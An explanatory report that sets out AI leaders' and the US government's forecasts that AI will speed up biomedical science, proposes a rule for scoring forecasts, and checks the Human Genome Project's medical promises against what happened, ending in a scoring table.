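# Forecasts of an AI-driven scientific revolution and the record of genomics, gene therapy and nanotechnology

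## What has been forecast for AI in science, and how can a forecast be checked?

Leaders of AI companies, and some researchers and governments, expect AI to speed up scientific research several times over, with the largest benefits in medicine. Scientists and officials made similar promises for the sequencing of the human genome, gene therapy and nanotechnology, and most of those promises are now old enough to check. Comparing them with the AI forecasts requires knowing what people have forecast for AI, by when, and what would count as each forecast coming true.

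### Amodei's forecast of 2024

The most detailed forecast is in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, who worked in biology and neuroscience before running Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. He guessed that AI could deliver "the next 50-100 years of biological progress in 5-10 years", which he calls the "compressed 21st century".

Amodei counts the five to ten years from the arrival of what he calls powerful AI, not from 2024. He defines it as a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, mathematics, engineering and writing. It can also use everything that a person working at a computer can use, and more skillfully than the most capable humans. It can independently complete tasks that take hours, days or weeks, asking for clarification when a good employee would. It has no body, but it can operate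 robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. Its owners can run millions of copies at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, and the copies can work separately or in teams. He summarizes this as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

He thought that powerful AI could come "as early as 2026" but could also take much longer. Several of the properties are matters of degree, and the definition includes no test an outsider could use to determine when a model had met it.

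Amodei then lists what he thinks the window might bring:

- Reliable prevention and treatment of nearly all natural infectious disease. Whether the diseases vanish everywhere, he says, depends on poverty and inequality as well.
- The elimination of most cancer. "Reductions of 95% or more in both mortality and incidence seem possible", he writes, incidence being the rate of new cases. Some rare and difficult cancers may persist.
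- Prevention of most genetic disease through embryo screening, and cures for most people who already have one, through a safer descendant of the gene-editing tool CRISPR.
- Prevention of Alzheimer's disease, though damage already done may be very hard to reverse.
- Better treatment of most other ailments, including diabetes and heart disease.
- Much greater control over weight, appearance and reproduction.
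- A doubling of the human lifespan, to about 150 years.
- From a separate chapter on neuroscience, the cure or prevention of most mental illness.

If powerful AI arrives in 2026, these results are forecast for 2031 to 2036. Amodei likewise imagines the whole list achieved 7 to 12 years after he wrote, on what he calls an aggressive timeline. Each year's delay makes both dates a year later, so an arrival in 2030 would give 2035 to 2040.

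Amodei notes that cancer death rates have fallen by about 2% a year for the last few decades, and infers that human science alone would eliminate most cancer within the century. At a steady 2% a year, death rates would fall by about 87% in a hundred years (0.98 to the power of 100 is roughly 0.13), and the forecast fall of 95% would take about 148 years. To fall by 95% in ten years, death rates would have to drop by about 26% a year; to do so in five, by about 45% a year.

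### How Amodei restated it in 2026

In January 2026 Amodei published a second long essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, about the dangers of AI (reported in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, 26 January 2026). He repeated the definition of powerful AI and said that it could be as little as one to two years away, or considerably further out. He wrote that the world would "likely" get a "century of scientific and economic progress compressed into a decade". If powerful AI arrives between early 2027 and early 2028 and the decade starts then, it ends in 2037 or 2038. In a footnote he added that many of the consequences for society, good and bad, may take a few years longer than the technology itself.

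Amodei's later statements were shorter, and their forecast periods began on the day he made them. According to The News International's *Anthropic's CEO Dario Amodei predicts AI could cure most diseases* (2026), he wrote in August 2026 that AI could help cure most human diseases within five to ten years. Mion's *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade* (2026) reports that he gave the same range on 23 September, after Claude discovered a molecular machine that may work as a new kind of gene editor. Sina's Chinese-language account, *Anthropic CEO：AI有望在未来10年内“治愈大多数疾病”* (2026), includes a condition. Amodei said the goal may become reality if people can apply AI at every stage of biomedical research and development.

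On 10 November 2026 Anthropic began selling its shares to investors with a roadshow video. *Can AI cure cancer?* (Constantin 2026) quotes Amodei as saying in the video that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness "will be relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade". This is a stronger claim than the one in the 2024 essay. It drops the word "could" and the proviso about powerful AI, and it predicts the end of heart disease, for which he had earlier expected better treatment. The end date has hardly changed, since ten years from November 2026 falls in 2036, the year the original forecast window would close on its fastest schedule.

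A chief executive who is selling shares has reason to sound confident. Anthropic's seven co-founders are more cautious in their letter for the same offering, where they write of AI "potentially curing" these diseases and bringing cures "within reach".

Physicians and critics answered within days. Constantin reports that Karl Lauterbach, Germany's former health minister, called the ten-year timeline impossible. Marcus (2026), in *Eli Lilly CEO becomes latest to push back*, objected that cancer is more than one disease and will take more than a decade to eradicate, and he dismissed a cure for mental illness on that schedule as fantasy. Shrivastav, in *AI To End Cancer, Alzheimer's & Heart Disease?*, reports drug company executives' argument that AI cannot skip clinical trials and regulatory approval. Some of these objections are also dated forecasts. Marcus's forecast about cancer contradicts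 Amodei's, and the same evidence will test both in November 2036.

### Hassabis and the Genesis Mission

Demis Hassabis runs Google DeepMind and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. In April 2025 he was interviewed on the American television programme *60 Minutes*. CBS News, its broadcaster, reported that he believed the end of disease could be within reach in the next decade. Business Today's *AI could eradicate all disease in just 10 years* (2025) called this an audacious claim. Hassabis's own words were less definite. VentureBeat quotes him as saying, "I think one day maybe we can cure all disease", with the help of AI. According to the blog Fanatical Futurist (2025), when the interviewer pressed him on the end of disease, he replied, "I think that's within reach. Maybe within the next decade or so". A decade from the interview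 would be about 2035.

He also made a narrower claim about drug design. He said designing a single drug now takes ten years and billions of dollars, and that AI could "maybe" cut the time to months or even weeks. Fortune (2026) reported in February that he thought drug discovery could become "1,000 times more efficient". Isomorphic Labs, the Google spin-off where Hassabis is applying AlphaFold to medicine, had cancer drugs in preclinical testing (the stage before trials in people) and hoped to start clinical trials by the end of 2026.

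Governments have also made forecasts. President Trump launched the Genesis Mission on 24 November 2025 to build a shared AI platform for US federal science around the Department of Energy's 17 national laboratories. The mission's best-known target, given in the department's *Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025), is to use AI and advanced computing to "double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade". Doubling by November 2035 would require average growth of about 7.2% a year.

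The White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), the executive order behind the programme, does not include the doubling. It sets deadlines for the Secretary of Energy: a list of at least 20 scientific challenges within 60 days, an inventory of computing resources within 90, a plan for datasets within 120 and a review of robotic laboratories within 240. Within 270 days, by 21 August 2026, the Secretary must "seek to demonstrate" a first working version of the platform on at least one challenge. Yearly reports must then cover items such as publications, prototypes and "measurable scientific advances". The order does not define productivity or impact, or specify how to measure either.

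Darío Gil, who directs the mission, used more modest wording in June 2026. Nextgov's *Energy expects Genesis Mission will double R&D productivity in coming decade* (2026) quotes him as saying "we seek to double" the output of American research within a decade. Scientific American describes the doubling as a central goal. It also quotes Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, who said that the programme will shorten discovery "from years to days or even hours" but gave no date.

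### Forecasts, goals and possibilities

A fair reading of these statements distinguishes forecasts, goals and possibilities. A forecast is a claim that something will happen, with a date or a probability. A goal is what a programme aims to achieve, whether or not the people who set it expect to succeed. A possibility is only a claim that something could happen.

| Speaker and date | Statement | Kind | Due |
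|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, October 2024 | 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 | Forecast, conditional on powerful AI | 2031–2036 if powerful AI arrives in 2026 |
| Amodei, October 2024 | Cancer cases and deaths down 95% or more | Possibility ("seem possible") | Same window |
| Hassabis, April 2025 | The end of disease | Possibility ("maybe") | About 2035 |
| Department of Energy, November 2025 | Productivity and impact of US science doubled | Goal | November 2035 |
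| Amodei, January 2026 | A century of progress in a decade | Forecast ("likely"), conditional on powerful AI | 2037–2038 if powerful AI arrives in 2027 or early 2028 |
| Hassabis, February 2026 | First clinical trials at Isomorphic Labs | Goal ("hopes") | End of 2026 |
| Amodei, September 2026 | Most diseases cured | Possibility, if AI enters every stage of research | 2031–2036 |
| Amodei, November 2026 | Cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness gone | Forecast ("will") | November 2036 |

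Some rows are open to argument. The Department of Energy's sentence uses "will" with "harness" and gives the doubling as the purpose. Amodei introduced his 2024 list as what "we might expect" and warned that it would almost certainly prove wrong in the details, but he also said he meant his predictions earnestly. It seems fair to hold him to the general scale of the list and to treat the 95% as an illustration of it.

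A conditional forecast also contains two claims, and a reader has to multiply their probabilities to get the chance that the forecast comes true. On the 2024 scheme, the results take at least five years, so they can be in place by the end of 2036 only if powerful AI arrives by the end of 2031. Suppose, for illustration, that such an arrival has a 60% chance, and that the results then have a 50% chance of following in time. The chance of both is 0.6 × 0.5, or 30%, so a forecast can be unlikely even when each of its claims sounds likely.

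### Inside view and outside view

The 1993 paper *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the management scholar Dan Lovallo, describes two ways to judge how far to believe a forecast before its date arrives. Someone who takes the inside view studies the plan, people, steps and obstacles of the case itself. Someone who takes the outside view sets those details aside and looks at how a group of similar past cases, called the reference class, turned out. The base rate is the share of cases in that class that had a given outcome.

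Their example was a team, including Kahneman, that was writing a school curriculum on decision making. The members estimated that it would take 18 to 30 months. Kahneman asked one member, a curriculum expert, how comparable teams had fared. He said about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken at least seven years. Yet he had just given an estimate within the team's range, without connecting it to what he knew about other teams. The team took eight years to finish the curriculum.

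Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish scholar of large projects, turned the outside view into a procedure for planners. In 2002, he and two colleagues reported that costs had exceeded the estimate in about nine out of ten of the 258 railways, roads, bridges and tunnels they studied. Railways cost on average some 45% more than forecast. A planner using the procedure ranks the cost overruns of past projects of the same type and adds enough to the new budget to cover, say, eight out of ten of them.

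Choosing a reference class is easy for transport projects, because railways are much alike and each has a budget. For AI in science the choice is disputed, and different classes give different base rates. A sceptic may pick earlier programmes that promised medical revolutions, while an enthusiast may pick electricity or the computer, or may deny that anything in the past resembles a machine that does research. The outside view is also only a starting point, and good evidence about the case can move a forecast far from it.

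Amodei argues mostly from the inside view, expecting a tenfold speed-up because of how he thinks discoveries come about. He also uses the outside view, citing past evidence both for and against his forecasts. He supports his forecast of a doubled lifespan with the rise in life expectancy from about 40 to about 75 years during the twentieth century. But he grants that the mathematicians, computer scientists and physicists who moved into biology over the past 30 years did well without having "the truly transformative impact initially hoped for", which is a rough base rate that counts against him.

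### Tools and payoffs

It also matters whether a forecast about science predicts a tool milestone or a payoff. A tool milestone is a technical result that researchers can use, such as a finished genome sequence or a proved theorem. A payoff is a benefit outside the laboratory, such as a treatment in common use, a fall in deaths or new revenue. Amodei's September statement includes both, since the possible gene editor that Claude found is a tool milestone and the cure of most diseases would be a payoff. Hassabis also combines them, with faster drug design as the tool milestone and the end of disease as the payoff. Anthropic's founders write that their models can cut the time needed for a clinical trial report "from months to minutes", which helps the people who run trials, but it is unclear how much sooner a patient would get the drug.

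A forecaster can be right about a tool but wrong about its benefits. In that case, anyone who checks only one of the two claims and applies the result to both will misjudge the other.

### The scoring rule

A forecast also needs a resolution criterion, a rule fixed in advance that decides whether it came true. Without one, an admirer can always find some sense in which the speaker was right, and a critic some sense in which the speaker was wrong. One rule has to serve for genomics, gene therapy, nanotechnology and AI alike. It has six marks, which describe the state of things in December 2026:

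- Met on time: the whole of what the speaker described happened by the due date.
- Met late: the whole of it happened, but after the due date. The lag goes with the mark, and is the time between the promised date and the real one.
- Partly met: the due date has passed and only a separable part has come true, or a measured quantity has moved at least half as far as the speaker said.
- Not met: the due date has passed and less than that has happened. The lag is still running, so the years since the due date are a minimum.
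- Not yet due.
- Cannot be scored: the statement has no date, or no observation could settle it, or it was only a possibility, which is compatible with every outcome.

A statement that names a year falls due on the last day of that year. If the speaker gave a range, the later end counts, and "within a decade" means ten years from the day of the statement. The time allowed for a conditional forecast starts when its condition is met, unless the speaker also committed to a calendar date. A promise about patients is judged by results in patients, and one approved treatment for a rare disorder does not fulfil a promise about everyday medicine. Goals get the same six marks but are counted separately, because an agency that misses its target has not necessarily made a false prediction.

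The base rate is then the number of forecasts met on time divided by the number that have fallen due and can be scored. This calculation leaves out vague forecasts, so only people who made specific ones can be counted as wrong. A report should therefore give the number of unscorable statements next to the base rate.

Amodei's sentence from the roadshow video is a test case for the rule. It is a forecast, since "I think" softens "will" without cancelling it, and "less than a decade" means before 10 November 2036. "Relics of the past" is not measurable, so the scorer has to supply a criterion, and the fairest source is Amodei's own figure from 2024. For cancer, the test is whether age-adjusted rates of new cases and of deaths in the United States are 95% lower than in 2026. Falls of that size would count as "met on time", falls of at least 47.5% as "partly met", and anything smaller as "not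 met". If death rates simply kept falling by 2% a year, they would be about 18% lower by 2036, which is so far from 95% that using another country or base year would hardly change the verdict.

The same test can be used for heart disease, and the rate of new cases would work for Alzheimer's. Mental illness is harder to check because the only measure is a survey of how many people fit a diagnosis, and psychiatrists revise the diagnostic criteria. The sentence counts as met only if the forecast holds for all four diseases. As of December 2026, it is marked "not yet due".

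Other forecasts are harder to check under this rule. Amodei's headline figure of 50 to 100 years of progress cannot be scored directly, because nobody can observe what biologists would have achieved by 2075 or 2125 without AI. His list of diseases has to be scored instead. He concedes in a footnote that a doubled lifespan might be impossible to confirm within the forecast window, because no one will have had time to reach 150. The Genesis Mission's doubling cannot be scored until its managers specify what they are counting.

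### Three earlier programmes

Most of the forecasts made for three recent programmes can now be checked because their dates have passed. The Human Genome Project, an international effort that ran from 1990 to 2003, set out to read the roughly three billion chemical letters of human DNA, and its leaders expected the result to change medicine. Early gene therapy, whose first approved American trial began in 1990, tried to treat disease by putting working genes into patients' cells. The national nanotechnology initiatives, beginning with the one President Bill Clinton announced in January 2000, funded research on materials and devices a few billionths of a metre across, in the expectation of new industries and treatments.

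## What did the Human Genome Project promise, and what came of it?

The Human Genome Project officially began on 1 October 1990. Its planners at the US Department of Energy and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) planned to complete the full sequence of human DNA by 2005 for about $3 billion. Francis Collins, a physician whose laboratory helped to find the cystic fibrosis gene in 1989, led the project from 1993 and made most of the forecasts by which people now judge it.

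Sequencing the human genome took only a small fraction of the $3 billion budget, according to the Department of Energy. The project also paid for studies of yeast, worms, flies and mice, new machines and software, and research on ethics. The teams mapped the chromosomes first, because a sequencing machine reads only short fragments and a map shows where each fragment belongs.

Work went faster than planned, and in 1998 the project's leaders moved the finishing date forward to 2003 (Collins, 1999, *Medical and Societal Consequences of the Human Genome Project*). They announced a draft in June 2000 and a finished sequence on 14 April 2003. The project ended two and a half years early and cost $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars, according to *International Consortium Completes Human Genome Project* (2003), a notice from the National Human Genome Research Institute, which Collins then directed.

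The finished sequence had fewer than one error in 10,000 letters and covered about 99% of the regions that contain genes. The project met its goal on time by its working definition of a finished sequence, which left out stretches that the machines of the time could not read. One team first met that definition for a single chromosome in 1999. Just under 400 gaps remained in the unreadable stretches, and a later consortium did not fill them until 2022, so the sequence was 17 years late if the goal was to read every letter.

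### The medical promises

President Clinton announced the draft human genome sequence at the White House on 26 June 2000. He said genome science would "revolutionize the diagnosis, prevention and treatment of most, if not all, human diseases", but gave no date for this in the White House transcript, *Remarks by the President, Prime Minister Tony Blair of England* (2000). He also promised a virtually error-free sequence in less than three years, and the project kept that promise. Craig Venter, whose company Celera Genomics had raced the public project, said there was "at least the potential" to bring cancer deaths to zero "during our lifetimes".

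At the press briefing that followed, a reporter asked when the big breakthroughs might come. According to the White House transcript (2000), Venter replied that nobody could predict which diseases would benefit first, and that the ones people care about most could take longer. Collins predicted that within 10 years anyone would be able to learn their genetic risk of common illnesses such as diabetes and heart disease. In perhaps 15 or 20 years, he said, there would be "a complete transformation in therapeutic medicine", with treatments aimed much more precisely at the molecular fault in diseases like cancer and mental illness.

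In his 1999 lecture, Francis Collins described a hypothetical patient in 2010. John is 23, smokes a pack of cigarettes a day and has high cholesterol, and his father died at 48. He takes 15 genetic tests from one cheek swab and gets the results in a week. His lifetime risk of lung cancer is 40%, six times the average, and his risk of coronary artery disease is 70%, two and a half times the average. His doctor prescribes drugs chosen to suit his genes, which bring his heart risk down to normal, and plans yearly colonoscopies from the age of 45. John is frightened by his lung cancer risk and gives up smoking. Several of the genes in his test results were hypothetical because nobody had found them yet.

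Collins also put six forecasts for 2010 on a slide, which Collins (2010), in *Has the revolution arrived?*, later reprinted:

- Predictive genetic tests for a dozen conditions.
- Ways to reduce the risk for several of those conditions.
- Many primary-care providers starting to practise genetic medicine.
- Genetic testing of embryos widely available, with fierce debate about its limits.
- A US ban on genetic discrimination.
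- Unequal access to genetic medicine, especially in the developing world.

Collins and the geneticist Victor McKusick (2001), in *Implications of the Human Genome Project for Medical Science*, expected genetic prediction of disease risk and drug response to reach the medical mainstream "in the next decade or so". *Implications of the Genome Project for Medical Science*, a longer version for the public by Collins, McKusick and Jegalian, forecast that by 2020 tests of drug response would be standard practice for many drugs. Gene-based "designer drugs" would be coming on the market for diabetes, hypertension, mental illness and many other conditions. Every tumour would probably undergo "precise molecular fingerprinting", and doctors would match the treatment to the fingerprint. The article also forecast that researchers would begin to find genes for some of the most common illnesses within five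 to seven years.

Drell and Adamson (2000), who worked at the Energy Department and one of its laboratories, went further. They expected the number of drugs to grow at least sixfold by 2020, from about 500, with engineered cells producing all of them. Each person's medical record would contain a complete genome. Toxic reactions to drugs would fall dramatically, and routine gene therapy would make several hundred single-gene diseases curable. They also expected scientists to have complete genomes for perhaps 1,000 different organisms.

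The most striking forecast of the period was that the average lifespan would reach 90 years by 2030. Collins made it in a talk in Lyon early in 2001, according to the Progress Educational Trust, a British charity. At Harvard that February he said only that the lifespan "ought to increase" (Harvard Magazine, 2001). But his own slides for a meeting of science writers in June 2010, *Perspectives on the Human Genome Project* (Collins, 2010), include "Average life span reaches 90 years" in the list for 2030. Life expectancy is now about 79 in the United States, some two years higher than in 2000, and about 85 in the longest-lived countries.

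### Collins's verdict and his critics

In April 2010 Collins reviewed his six forecasts for that year and judged that all had come true, "with some caveats". He was mostly right about the forecasts as worded. Laboratories and companies sold far more than a dozen predictive tests. A federal ban on genetic discrimination in health insurance and employment, the two areas he and his co-authors had named, became law on 21 May 2008.

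But the six predictions are nearly all about what would be available. Tests would exist, clinics would provide embryo diagnosis, Congress would pass a law, and poor people would have less access to all of it. None is about how many people would avoid a disease or live longer. Collins acknowledged in the same article that the effects on clinical medicine were "modest" and that the project had "not yet directly affected the health care of most individuals".

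Critics went through the list five days later in the blog post *The efficacy of predicting gene prediction* (2010). They agreed that there were dozens of tests but asked how accurate they were. The ways to reduce the risk of diabetes or obesity were diet and exercise, which doctors had recommended long before anyone sequenced a genome. The critics argued that embryo diagnosis owed little to the project and that unequal access was easy to predict. The geneticist Ken Weiss also asked what else the same money could have bought, which is harder to answer.

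That June, a New York Times reporter similarly wrote that after ten years geneticists were "almost back to square one" in their search for the causes of common illnesses, in an article whose opening the Center for Genetics and Society reposted. Scientific American reported that even Venter saw "still some way to go" before sequencing had a significant effect on health. Collins answered in *A genome story* that people overestimate the early effects of a transforming technology and underestimate the later ones. He told HealthDay that most of the revolution would come in the next 10 to 20 years, which moved its expected date from 2020 to as late as 2030.

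The Times article relied on a study that shows how useful the first decade of gene discoveries was to doctors. Paynter, Chasman and colleagues (2010), in *Association Between a Literature-Based Genetic Risk Score and Cardiovascular Events in Women*, searched a public catalogue for variants (places where people's DNA differs) that genome scans had linked to heart disease or to a cause of it, such as high cholesterol. After removing near-duplicates, they had 101. Everyone has two copies of each place, so a woman could carry zero, one or two risky versions of each variant, and her score was the total. They compared the scores of 19,313 healthy white women with the women's health over a median of 12.3 years, during which there were 777 heart attacks, strokes, operations to reopen arteries and cardiovascular deaths.

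The women's genetic scores ranged from 73 to 125. The ten-year risk was 3.0% for the third of women with the lowest scores and 3.7% for the third with the highest. The c index, a standard measure of prediction, is the probability that a person who falls ill had a higher score than a person who did not, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The genetic score alone had a c index of 0.523. Adding it to the usual risk factors (age, cholesterol, blood pressure, smoking and diabetes) did not change their c index. Knowing whether a parent had had a heart attack before 60 remained useful.

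The study probably didn't miss an effect by chance, because it had a 90% probability of detecting one of little more than 1% per variant. A better explanation is that many of the 101 variants work by raising cholesterol or blood pressure, which a doctor can measure directly. However, the score was crude because it gave every variant the same weight, as nobody had reliable estimates of their separate effects. The result also applies only to white women, most of them middle-aged.

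### Why common diseases resisted

The forecasts of 2000 depended on a guess about how many genes contribute to a common disease. Collins and his co-authors thought that five to ten genes, "and perhaps more", were involved in diabetes. If that had been right, a few tests would have told people a good deal about their risk, and each gene would have been an obvious drug target. Collins's 2010 slides list the first nine regions that genome scans had linked to type 2 diabetes, which was already near the top of the five-to-ten range. Suzuki and colleagues counted 611 regions in *Genetic drivers of heterogeneity in type 2 diabetes pathophysiology* (2024).

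Variants with tiny effects are hard to find because a genome scan involves so many tests. It compares the DNA of people with and without a disease at about a million places. By the usual scientific standard, which tolerates a false alarm once in 20 tests, a million tests would produce 50,000 false alarms. Researchers therefore accept a variant only if chance would produce so strong a link about once in 20 million tests. A variant that raises risk by a few per cent rarely meets that standard unless the study has hundreds of thousands of people, and the early scans had a few thousand.

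This left a puzzle that geneticists call missing heritability. Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait within a population that comes from genetic differences, and researchers estimate it by comparing relatives. For common diseases, the variants found by 2010 accounted for only a small part of it. Collins compared the rest to dark matter and thought much of it would probably be found as the technology improved, though he gave no firm date.

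Most of the missing heritability has now been accounted for. Wainschtein, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Estimation and mapping of the missing heritability of human phenotypes*, analysed the complete genomes of 347,630 people of European ancestry from UK Biobank, a long-running health study. Their method measures whether people who share slightly more DNA are also slightly more alike in a trait, without identifying the individual variants responsible. Across 34 traits and diseases, the 40 million variants in the data accounted for about 88% of the heritability estimated from relatives, with common variants contributing 68 percentage points and rare ones 20. Several of the researchers, including the first author, work for Illumina, which sells sequencing machines, but the result fits what smaller studies had suggested for height and body mass.

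This result also limits how accurate genetic prediction can be. For chronic heart disease, all the variants together accounted for about 23% of the differences in people's underlying risk, and for hypertension about 25%. A perfect score built on them could not explain more, since the rest depends on other genetic effects, how people live and chance. So John's doctor could never have had a table as informative as the one in the 1999 lecture. Joyner and Paneth, in *Promises, promises, and precision medicine*, add that nobody has found a gene that multiplies the risk of lung cancer by six, while smoking multiplies it by 20 to 100. They also cite a review of 18 studies in which telling people their genetic risks did not change their habits.

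Genetic findings are also hard to turn into treatments. About 79% of the rare-variant heritability in the Wainschtein study lay outside the parts of DNA that code for proteins. Drugs usually act on proteins, and a variant between genes gives little indication of which protein to target.

### Where genomic medicine stood by 2026

Genetic risk scores have improved since 2010, because researchers now weight each variant and use many more of them. In *Predictive Accuracy of a Polygenic Risk Score–Enhanced Prediction Model* (2020), Elliott, Bodinier and colleagues tested a large score for coronary artery disease on about 350,000 UK Biobank participants. Adding it to the usual risk factors raised the c index from 0.76 to 0.78, a small gain where Paynter had found none. Most doctors still do not use such scores.

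Testing for drug response is in a similar position, although the evidence for it is stronger. Genes affect how fast a person breaks down many medicines, so a standard dose can be too much for one patient and useless for another. In 2021, when the trade magazine GEN asked experts to compare Collins's forecasts with events, Mary Relling, a pharmacist at St. Jude Children's Research Hospital, said that testing patients before prescribing "remains relatively rare in the United States and elsewhere". Doctors often do not know how to act on a result, and insurers do not always pay.

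Joyner and Paneth point to trials in which genetic dosing of the blood thinner warfarin brought no benefit. Swen, van der Wouden and colleagues (2023) found a benefit in a broader trial of nearly 7,000 patients in seven European countries, reported in *A 12-gene pharmacogenetic panel to prevent adverse drug reactions*. About 21% of the patients whose doctors had the test results suffered a significant adverse reaction, compared with about 29% of the others. Drell and Adamson were therefore right that testing could make drugs safer, but few patients get it, and the high rate among untested patients is a sign that toxic reactions have not become rare.

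The forecasts came closest to being right about cancer. Oncologists routinely test lung, breast and colorectal tumours for particular mutations and choose drugs accordingly. Jesse Salk, an oncologist who also runs a sequencing company, told GEN that Collins's forecast was "more on the mark than he probably realized". In 2010 Collins gave the example of crizotinib, a drug for the roughly 5% of lung cancer patients whose tumours have a particular gene fusion. About three-quarters of those patients respond to it.

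The other 95% need other treatments, which is the problem with "every tumour". Joyner and Paneth cite a randomized trial in which choosing drugs by tumour sequencing did no better than conventional treatment, and note that few tumours have a mutation that any drug can target. Salk agreed that the number of available treatments limits what doctors can do with a fingerprint. In 2024 the European Society for Medical Oncology recommended routine broad sequencing only for certain advanced cancers.

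These drugs are also not the main reason that age-adjusted cancer death rates in the United States fell by more than 30% in 25 years. Cooper and Paneth (2020), in *Will Precision Medicine Lead to a Healthier Population?*, attribute 40% to 50% of the fall among men to less smoking. They, like Joyner and Paneth, argue that research money should go to public health instead of genomics, but the smoking figure does not depend on that argument.

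Outside cancer, sequencing has helped most with rare diseases caused by a fault in one gene. The Jackson Laboratory, a genetics research institute, says clinical benefits first appeared in these diseases and in cancers with known driver mutations. Scientists knew fewer than 100 disease genes in 1990 and more than 1,400 by 2003, according to NHGRI. Joyner and Paneth wrote in January 2019 that gene-based drugs for cystic fibrosis had modest effects at a huge cost. Later that year, a three-drug combination improved patients' lung function by about 14 percentage points over a placebo. Collins and others had found the cystic fibrosis gene 30 years earlier, before the Human Genome Project began.

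### Genetic evidence and new drugs

The genome may be most useful to medicine for showing drug companies which proteins to target. The health of people born with a gene that does not work can show what a drug blocking that gene's protein would do. People with a broken copy of the gene PCSK9 have low cholesterol and few heart attacks, and since 2015 doctors have been able to prescribe drugs that block the PCSK9 protein.

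Joyner and Paneth objected that the clues to PCSK9 came from rare families, not from genome scans of large populations, and that the scans had not filled the industry's drug pipeline. Minikel, Painter and colleagues (2024) tested the general claim in *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success* by matching drug programmes against a large collection of genetic findings. Programmes in which the gene for the drug's target had a known link to the disease were 2.6 times as likely to get from the first trials in people to approval as those without one. A 2015 estimate from the same line of research was about two times.

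The advantage depended on how sure researchers were that they had the right gene, but hardly at all on the size of the variant's effect. This supports Collins, who in his 2010 slides called it a misconception that a weak variant means a poor drug target. A drug can shut down a protein even if the variant changes its activity only slightly. Razuvayevskaya, Lopez and colleagues (2024) found in *Genetic factors associated with reasons for clinical trial stoppage* that trials stopped because the drug did not work were less likely to have genetic evidence behind them.

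Even with a ratio of 2.6, most drugs with genetic support fail. If 8 in 100 unsupported drugs reached the market, about 21 in 100 supported ones would. Genetic findings also don't shorten the years of trials that any drug needs. The comparison is observational, so some of the advantage may come from companies choosing well-understood targets for other reasons.

### The fall in sequencing costs

The price of sequencing fell far faster than Collins expected. Around 2000, he did not expect the $1,000 genome until 2030. In April 2010 he forecast a price below $1,000 within three to five years, and that June he wrote that the price had fallen from about $400 million for the first human genome to $9,500. Illumina claimed to have reached $1,000 in 2014, according to GEN, and in 2020 the Chinese-owned company MGI presented a machine for $100 genomes.

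Estimates like these often differ in what they include (NHGRI, 2016), and a figure for chemicals and machine time leaves out much of the work of interpreting the result. By any accounting, though, the price fell enormously. At $1,000 each, the genomes in *Whole-genome sequencing of 490,640 UK Biobank participants* (UK Biobank Whole-Genome Sequencing Consortium, 2025) would cost about $490 million, not much more than the first one did.

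### Scoring the forecasts

Eric Green, who directed the genome institute in 2021, described bold predictions as a source of inspiration and a roadmap, which would make them more like goals. But Collins presented his as forecasts and scored them himself, so the table lists them as forecasts, counting any that he reworded only once. Only the 2005 deadline is a goal. The "About" column separates tools and payoffs from two weaker kinds of result, a service on offer (availability) and a law.

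A few marks are debatable. The forecast about primary-care providers used the vague words "many" and "begin", so a generous reader could accept Collins's own verdict that it came true by 2010. But Laura Hercher, who trains genetic counsellors, told GEN in 2021 that doctors were still uncomfortable interpreting genetic results and that medicine remained "well short of the goal". John's visit to the doctor counts as partly met because by 2010 a person could buy a broad set of risk tests, but could not get the precise risks or the matching drugs. Collins and McKusick defined "designer drugs" as drugs aimed at pathways that genomic research had found to be faulty, and no such drug for diabetes, hypertension or mental illness was in common use by 2020. The sixfold growth that Drell and Adamson forecast would have required about 2,500 new drugs, and American regulators approved well under 1,000.

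| Statement | Speaker and date | Due | About | Mark in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full human sequence | Project planners, 1988 (goal) | 2005 | Tool | Met on time (2003) |
| Virtually error-free final draft | Clinton, 2000 | April 2003 | Tool | Met on time |
| First genes for some common illnesses | Collins and colleagues, about 2001 | 2008 | Tool | Met on time (from 2005) |
| Genetic basis of most diseases understood | Collins, 2001 | 2010 | Tool | Not met (nearly 16 years so far) |
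| Genome for under $1,000 | Collins, 2010 | April 2015 | Tool | Met on time (2014, on Illumina's figure) |
| 1,000 complete genomes of organisms | Drell and Adamson, 2000 | 2020 | Tool | Met on time (by 2010) |
| Predictive tests for a dozen conditions | Collins, 2000 | 2010 | Availability | Met on time |
| Ways to reduce risk for several of them | Collins, 2000 | 2010 | Availability | Met on time |
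| Embryo diagnosis widely available | Collins, 2000 | 2010 | Availability | Met on time |
| Access still unequal | Collins, 2000 | 2010 | Availability | Met on time |
| US ban on genetic discrimination | Collins, 2000 | 2010 | Law | Met on time (2008) |
| Many primary-care providers practising genetic medicine | Collins, 2000 | 2010 | Payoff | Not met (nearly 16 years so far) |
| Care like John's | Collins, 1999 | 2010 | Payoff | Partly met |
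| Genetic prediction of disease and drug response in the mainstream | Collins and McKusick, 2001 | 2011 | Payoff | Not met (nearly 15 years so far) |
| Treatment transformed, in cancer and mental illness among others | Collins, 2000 | June 2020 | Payoff | Partly met (cancer) |
| Drug-response testing standard for many drugs | Collins and colleagues, about 2001 | 2020 | Payoff | Partly met (a few drugs) |
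| Gene-based drugs for diabetes, hypertension and mental illness | Collins and colleagues, about 2001 | 2020 | Payoff | Not met (nearly 6 years so far) |
| Every tumour profiled and therapy matched to it | Collins and colleagues, about 2001 | 2020 | Payoff | Partly met (some cancers) |
| Six times as many drugs | Drell and Adamson, 2000 | 2020 | Payoff | Not met (nearly 6 years so far) |
| A complete genome in each medical record | Drell and Adamson, 2000 | 2020 | Payoff | Not met (nearly 6 years so far) |
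| Dramatic fall in toxic drug reactions | Drell and Adamson, 2000 | 2020 | Payoff | Not met (nearly 6 years so far) |
| Several hundred single-gene diseases curable by gene therapy | Drell and Adamson, 2000 | 2020 | Payoff | Not met (nearly 6 years so far) |
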